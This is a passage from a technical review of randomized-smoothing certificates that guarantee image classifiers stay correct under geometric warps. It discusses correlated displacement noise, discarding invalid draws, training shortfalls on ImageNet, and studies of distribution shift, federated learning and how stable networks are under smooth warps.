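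The usual scores for certificates would not show this as an improvement. Hong and colleagues score an uneven region by the radius of the largest ball inside it, which here is almost zero. The volume-based radius of Eiras and colleagues would shrink by 21 orders of magnitude, because nearly all the directions are rough fields. They also call one certificate superior to another if its region contains the other's, but here neither region contains the other. Anyone who cares about elastic warps would have to measure the certificate directly on smooth fields.

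Blurring the noise should also raise pA. Under independent noise of 1.6 pixels, a third of horizontally adjacent pixel pairs swap their reading order. With blurred noise, the root-mean-square difference between neighbours' shifts is only 0.28 pixels, and about one pair in 5,000 swaps. The noisy copies are then mostly true elastic warps instead of scrambled pictures.

Indirect evidence suggests that networks cope better with smoother warps. Kim and colleagues trained a network to divide aerial photographs into regions such as roads and buildings, and warped the training images but not their labels. At α = 100, the score (the average overlap between predicted and true regions) was 14.4 with a blur of 1 pixel and 76.4 with a blur of 10, against 77.4 without any warping. Most of that difference arises because the wider blur also makes the shifts ten times smaller. When the shifts were about 5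 pixels in both cases, the score was 54.7 with a blur of 1 pixel (α = 30) and 70.7 with a blur of 3 (α = 100), so smoothness itself seems to help. But Kim and colleagues measured how warped training images affect accuracy on ordinary ones, while pA depends on recognising warped images.

Kim and colleagues draw the shifts from a uniform distribution, which has to change before the recipe can produce a useful certificate. Uniform noise gives a guarantee in the ℓ1 norm of z, and a translation changes all 1,024 horizontal entries of z at once. With the same blur and typical shift, the certificate could therefore never cover a translation of more than 0.04 pixels. Drawing the shifts from a Gaussian distribution avoids this limit.

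Noise blurred at a single width certifies almost no displacement at wavelengths much shorter than the blur. Adding independent fields with different blur widths would spread the certified radius more evenly across wavelengths, because their covariances add. *Deformation-Recovery Diffusion Model (DRDM)* (2024) builds random fields at several scales to generate medical images. It requires the displacement at each position to be normally distributed and only a tiny share of the volume to fold. Both properties are also convenient for smoothing.

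No published certificate appears to use correlated noise on displacement fields. *3DeformRS*, the extension to point clouds, covers seven deformations, none of which is a random smooth field. The radii in the table therefore follow from the theorem, and nobody has measured the pA that a trained network would reach under such noise.

### Keeping the noise within bounds

Gaussian noise occasionally produces invalid warps, such as one with a negative scaling factor or one that folds the image. A program can handle these in two ways, which affect the certificate differently. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) analyzes both.

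The program can repair a bad draw, for example by replacing every scaling factor below 0.3 with 0.3. The repair is a fixed step between the noise and the network, so the ordinary radius still holds. The program can instead discard bad draws and count votes only among the rest, but the standard proof doesn't cover this case. The vote share becomes a ratio whose denominator, the probability of keeping a draw, changes as the attacker moves the centre of the noise.

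Khilji and colleagues give an example in which the usual formula certifies too large a radius. The noise acts on one number with σ = 1, and the program keeps only draws below −1, which vote for class 0, or above 1, which vote for class 1. With the centre at −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula certifies a radius of 0.19. But the predicted class changes when the centre passes zero, which is only 0.1 away.

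They also prove that the usual formula stays valid if the set of permitted draws is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its members. The positive scaling factors form a convex set, so one could smooth over scaling with Gaussian noise, discard negative factors and keep the Gaussian radius.

Khilji and colleagues don't discuss image warps, but their theorem also applies to the flow constraint, which limits the difference between neighbouring shifts to γ. The constraint consists of linear inequalities, so the fields that satisfy it form a convex set. With independent noise on every pixel, discarding the draws that violate the constraint is impractical, because practically no draw satisfies all the inequalities. With the blurred noise above and γ = 1 pixel, at least a fifth of the draws would satisfy them. The program could then smooth over only fields that satisfy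 the constraint and still use the ordinary formula.

The set of displacement fields that don't fold an image is not convex. Leaving the image unchanged and rotating it by 180 degrees both avoid folding, but the average of their displacement fields sends every pixel to the centre of the image. A program that discards folded copies therefore can't rely on the usual formula for the certified radius.

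When some copies fold and are discarded, Khilji and colleagues still include them in the total number of draws. If 20% of the copies fold and all the others vote for the same class, that class counts as having 80% of the draws, and its rivals have almost none. The certified radius is then about 2.3σ, compared with 3.8σ for a unanimous vote without discarding. The theorem of Alfarra and colleagues permits folded copies, so the certificate remains valid if a program keeps them, and discarding them helps only if the network usually misclassifies them.

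## How far training explains the lost accuracy

A smoothed classifier may fail to certify an image because the warps destroy the information it needs, or because its base classifier never learned to recognise warped images. The certified radius doesn't show which is the cause, since the theorem uses only the average scores. Separating the two requires comparing differently trained networks under the same warps.

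### Training on the warps to be certified

Alfarra and colleagues train every base classifier on randomly warped images. Each time an image comes up, they draw a new warp from the family and noise level to be certified. *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* describes this as estimating the smoothed classifier's output from a single sample, so training that improves the scores on single warped copies also tends to raise pA.

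Each warp family and noise level needs its own network, so the tables for rotation, scaling, translation and affine warps alone list 69 networks across the three datasets. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks start from random weights, with a learning rate of 0.1 that drops tenfold after 30 epochs and again after 60. For ImageNet, Alfarra and colleagues fine-tune ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on ordinary photographs, for 30 epochs. The learning rate starts at 0.001 and drops tenfold every ten epochs.

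### The ImageNet translation result

For translations of up to 5 pixels on ImageNet, parameter smoothing achieves a certified accuracy of 48.2%, compared with 63.3% for *TSS*. Alfarra and colleagues attribute the shortfall to suboptimal training of the base classifier. They point out that its accuracy is only about 52% at radius zero, whatever the noise level, which is already below the 63.3% that *TSS* certifies at 5 pixels.

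The numbers support them. Going from radius zero to 5 pixels costs only about four points. The translation classifier in the published version of *TSS* is right on 73% of unshifted images, so the gap at radius zero is about 21 points, wider than the 15-point gap at 5 pixels. (The 63.3% comes from an earlier version, so the two *TSS* figures may belong to different classifiers.)

The warps are also too mild to explain such a loss. The strongest translation noise has a standard deviation of 6.7 pixels, or 3% of the image width, and tripling the noise to that level doesn't lower accuracy near radius zero. Accuracy at radius zero is similarly limited for scaling, at 51.0% with noise of only 10%.

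An ordinary network would probably have done better on scaling without any fine-tuning. *TSS* reports that one such network classified 50.0% of ImageNet test images correctly at every one of 100 random scalings of up to 30%. With uniform noise over that range, certifying a scaling of 20% requires

pA ≥ 1/2 + 0.2/(2 × 0.3) = 0.833.

An image with a lower pA would have less than a one in 80 million chance of surviving 100 random scalings. Smoothing the ordinary network should therefore certify about half of the images at 20%, whereas the fine-tuned network of Alfarra and colleagues certifies 40.0% at the same noise level. The two programs scale images slightly differently, but that is unlikely to account for the ten-point gap.

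So the lost accuracy comes from the base classifier, though probably not from too little fine-tuning. *TSS* also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with a learning rate of 0.001, and for only two epochs. It added a penalty for disagreement between differently warped copies of the same image, which should raise pA but hardly seems enough to explain 21 points on unshifted images. A preprocessing mismatch, such as feeding the network pixel values on a different scale from the one used in its original training, could produce the same pattern. The paper doesn't give enough detail to determine the cause.

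The same weakness must lower the other ImageNet results, including the 39% for rotations and the 42.8% for scaling. As a rough guess, a translation classifier with 73% accuracy that kept the same proportion of that accuracy at 5 pixels would certify about 68% of images, more than *TSS*. This estimate is optimistic, because the extra images it classified correctly would be harder and might have smaller radii.

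### Accuracy with and without training on the warp

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, asking whether certified robustness persists when the test images look different from the training images. Their main dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained a ResNet-50 on three of these styles and tested it on the fourth, repeating this with each style held out. They used the method of Alfarra and colleagues to certify the networks against rotation, translation, scaling, affine warps and cosine warps, and ordinary randomized smoothing to certify them against pixel noise.

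To explain the results, they also measured plain accuracy on warped images for networks trained with and without the warp. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a warp strength of 0.3. Each warp family has its own unit of strength, so the rows are not comparable.

| Warp | Familiar styles, untrained | Familiar styles, trained | Unseen style, untrained | Unseen style, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
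| Cosine | 36.9 | 80.0 | 28.8 | 53.5 |
| Affine | 75.1 | 87.9 | 61.7 | 68.4 |
| Rotation | 84.1 | 92.1 | 70.6 | 74.9 |
| Translation | 92.0 | 93.4 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| Scaling | 92.8 | 94.0 | 78.8 | 78.0 |

On unwarped images, an ordinary network scored 94.7% on the familiar styles and 80.2% on the unseen one. Cosine warps therefore lowered its accuracy by 58 points on the familiar styles, and training on the warps recovered 43 of them. On the unseen style, the warps lowered accuracy by 51 points, and training recovered 25. Ordinary networks lose little accuracy under translation and scaling, so training had little to recover.

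What the networks learn about warps carries over to unseen styles, as Alhamoud and colleagues conclude, but less well for the more flexible warp families. The gap between familiar and unseen styles is about 14 points without any warp. For networks trained on the warp, the gap stays near 15 points under translation but grows to 19 under affine warps and 26 under cosine warps.

The same measurements help clarify the unit of the cosine coefficients. At a strength of 0.1, cosine warps lowered the untrained network's accuracy on familiar styles from 94.7% to 81.1%. If the basis were orthonormal, a coefficient of 0.1 would move the pixels of a 224-pixel image by at most about a tenth of a pixel, which could hardly lower accuracy that much. Assuming both papers use the same code for the warps, the cosines must therefore have a height of about 1 or more. They may well be taller than 1, because affine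 warps of strength 0.1 lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. In that case, a cosine radius covers larger movements than the conversions above suggest.

Alhamoud and colleagues report their certified results mostly as curves. They say that the average certified radius for pixel noise falls by about 6% on the unseen style, and that a considerable portion of the certified robustness survives for all five kinds of warp. How different the unseen style looked didn't predict the loss. Photographs were the furthest from the other styles on two standard measures of image similarity, yet the average certified radius for translation was higher on unseen photographs than on the styles used in training. This may be because the ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

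Replacing ResNet-50 with ViT-Base, a transformer network, raised the average certified radius on unseen styles for every kind of warp. Both designs are now old, so a current network could probably certify larger radii than those reported in 2022.

A second experiment tested tumour detection on microscope images of tissue from the CAMELYON17 dataset. The networks were trained on images from four hospitals and tested on images from a fifth. Some of the certified robustness to scaling carried over, but for pixel noise the loss was four times as large as on PACS. The rotation certificates hardly changed between hospitals. The label depends only on whether a small central square contains tumour, and tissue looks much the same from any angle.

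### Certificates with less training data

*Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* keeps the network architecture and the certificate fixed and varies how much data each network learns from. In federated learning, each client, such as a hospital or a phone, trains on its own images and then sends its weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result back. In the main experiments, the clients trained a ResNet-18 for 90 epochs on randomly rotated or shifted CIFAR-10 images, and the server averaged their weights after every second epoch.

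When four clients each held about 12,500 training images, a network trained by one client alone had about the same certified accuracy against rotation as the shared network. When 10 clients held 5,000 images each, or 20 held 2,500 each, the shared network's advantage exceeded 20%. The gap between the best and worst clients was also much wider when they trained alone.

Training data can thus change certified accuracy about as much as moving from a narrow family of warps to a wider one. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data. A client with a tenth of the images also makes only a tenth as many weight updates in 90 epochs, so some of the solitary networks may not have trained for long enough.

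In another experiment, ten clients first trained a shared network on unwarped images, and then each briefly fine-tuned it on its own warp. When the noise was weak, this gave higher certified accuracy than having each client train alone on warped images from the start. With stronger noise, the two methods did about equally well with ten clients, but fine-tuning did better with 100. A good ordinary classifier therefore needs little extra training to become certifiable against mild rotations and translations, so the poor result of fine-tuning on ImageNet looks more like a fault in how it was done than a limit of fine-tuning itself.

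A third scheme trains a separate network for each client but penalises its distance from the average network. This gave better certificates than plain averaging for almost any penalty strength. All these results come from even, random splits of the data. Real clients often hold different kinds of images, and the study leaves that case to later work.

### Stability to smooth warps as something networks learn

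Neither study tests random local warps. The closest evidence comes from Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*. A diffeomorphism is a smooth warp with a smooth inverse, so it never folds the image. With x and y running from 0 to 1 across the image, they build the horizontal displacement from sine waves,

v₁(x, y) = Σ aᵢⱼ sin(iπx) sin(jπy),

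and the vertical one in the same way with its own coefficients. The sum runs over positive whole numbers i and j with i² + j² ≤ c², so a low cutoff c allows only broad waves. Every coefficient is Gaussian with mean zero and variance S/(i² + j²), where S sets the overall strength. The sines vanish at the border, which keeps the frame of the picture in place. Among all distributions with the same average steepness of the field, this one has the largest entropy, meaning that it favours no particular shape beyond what the steepness requires.

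They then compare how far a network's output f moves under such a warp with how far it moves under random pixel noise:

R = (typical ‖f(warped x) − f(x)‖²) / (typical ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²).

The noise η changes the pixel values by as much as the warps do on average, measured in the ℓ2 norm. A value of 1 means the network is as sensitive to smooth warps as to noise. Most measurements use warps that move pixels by about one pixel, because the result for much smaller warps depends on the interpolation method.

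Before training, R was close to 1 for every network. After training, it was usually between 0.01 and 0.1 for ResNet and EfficientNet, two modern designs at the time, on four datasets including ImageNet. Training raised R for simple fully connected networks, so they never became relatively stable. On CIFAR-10, R began to fall only with about 1,000 training images, and over part of the range beyond that it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images. Petrini and colleagues kept the number of weight updates constant, which the federated study did not, so the extra data must be responsible. Training on shifted or smoothly warped images changed R only slightly, which suggests that networks learn most of this stability from ordinary images.

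Across 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, the error rate on test images was close to 0.2√R, or about 2% at R = 0.01 and 6% at R = 0.1. The correlation between the logarithms of the error rate and R was 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.74 and 0.94 on four other datasets. These correlations don't show that stability causes accuracy, since whatever makes a network better may improve both.

A network with a low R can still change its output when the image is warped. With more training data, the networks always became more sensitive to pixel noise, while their sensitivity to warps rose in some cases and fell in others. R can therefore fall just because its denominator, the sensitivity to noise, grows. R also doesn't measure how many warped copies keep the right label, which is what a certificate depends on.

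Still, the results are encouraging for low-frequency families. Petrini and colleagues compare architectures at the cutoff c = 3, which leaves only four waves in each direction, or eight coefficients in total. The cosine family of Alfarra and colleagues has the same number. If good networks already tolerate such warps on average, low certified accuracy against them may be due more to noise that is too strong or training that is too weak than to a real conflict between accuracy and robustness.

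Their distribution would also make good smoothing noise. Let ‖∇v‖ be the square root of the sum of all squared slopes of the field, averaged over the image. For these waves, ‖∇v‖² equals π²/4 times the sum of all squared coefficients, each multiplied by its i² + j². Dividing each coefficient by its standard deviation, as the ellipsoid formula for uneven noise requires, gives the condition

‖∇v‖ ≤ (π/2)√S · R̄,

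with R̄ as in that formula. The certificate would thus limit the steepness of the field directly, which is close in spirit to the flow constraint. On CIFAR-10 with c = 3 and a typical shift of one pixel, the noise would almost never fold the image. With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certificate would cover a broad bulge that moves the centre of the image sideways by about 1.3 pixels. This follows from the theorem, but the pA that a trained network would reach is unknown.

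Petrini and colleagues stress that they study typical warps, whereas attacks search for the worst one. The ADef attack changed the predicted labels of nearly all ImageNet images with warps whose largest shift averaged under 0.6 pixels, which is smaller than the random warps that good networks tolerate. An ordinary network's average stability therefore doesn't guarantee stability to the worst warp.
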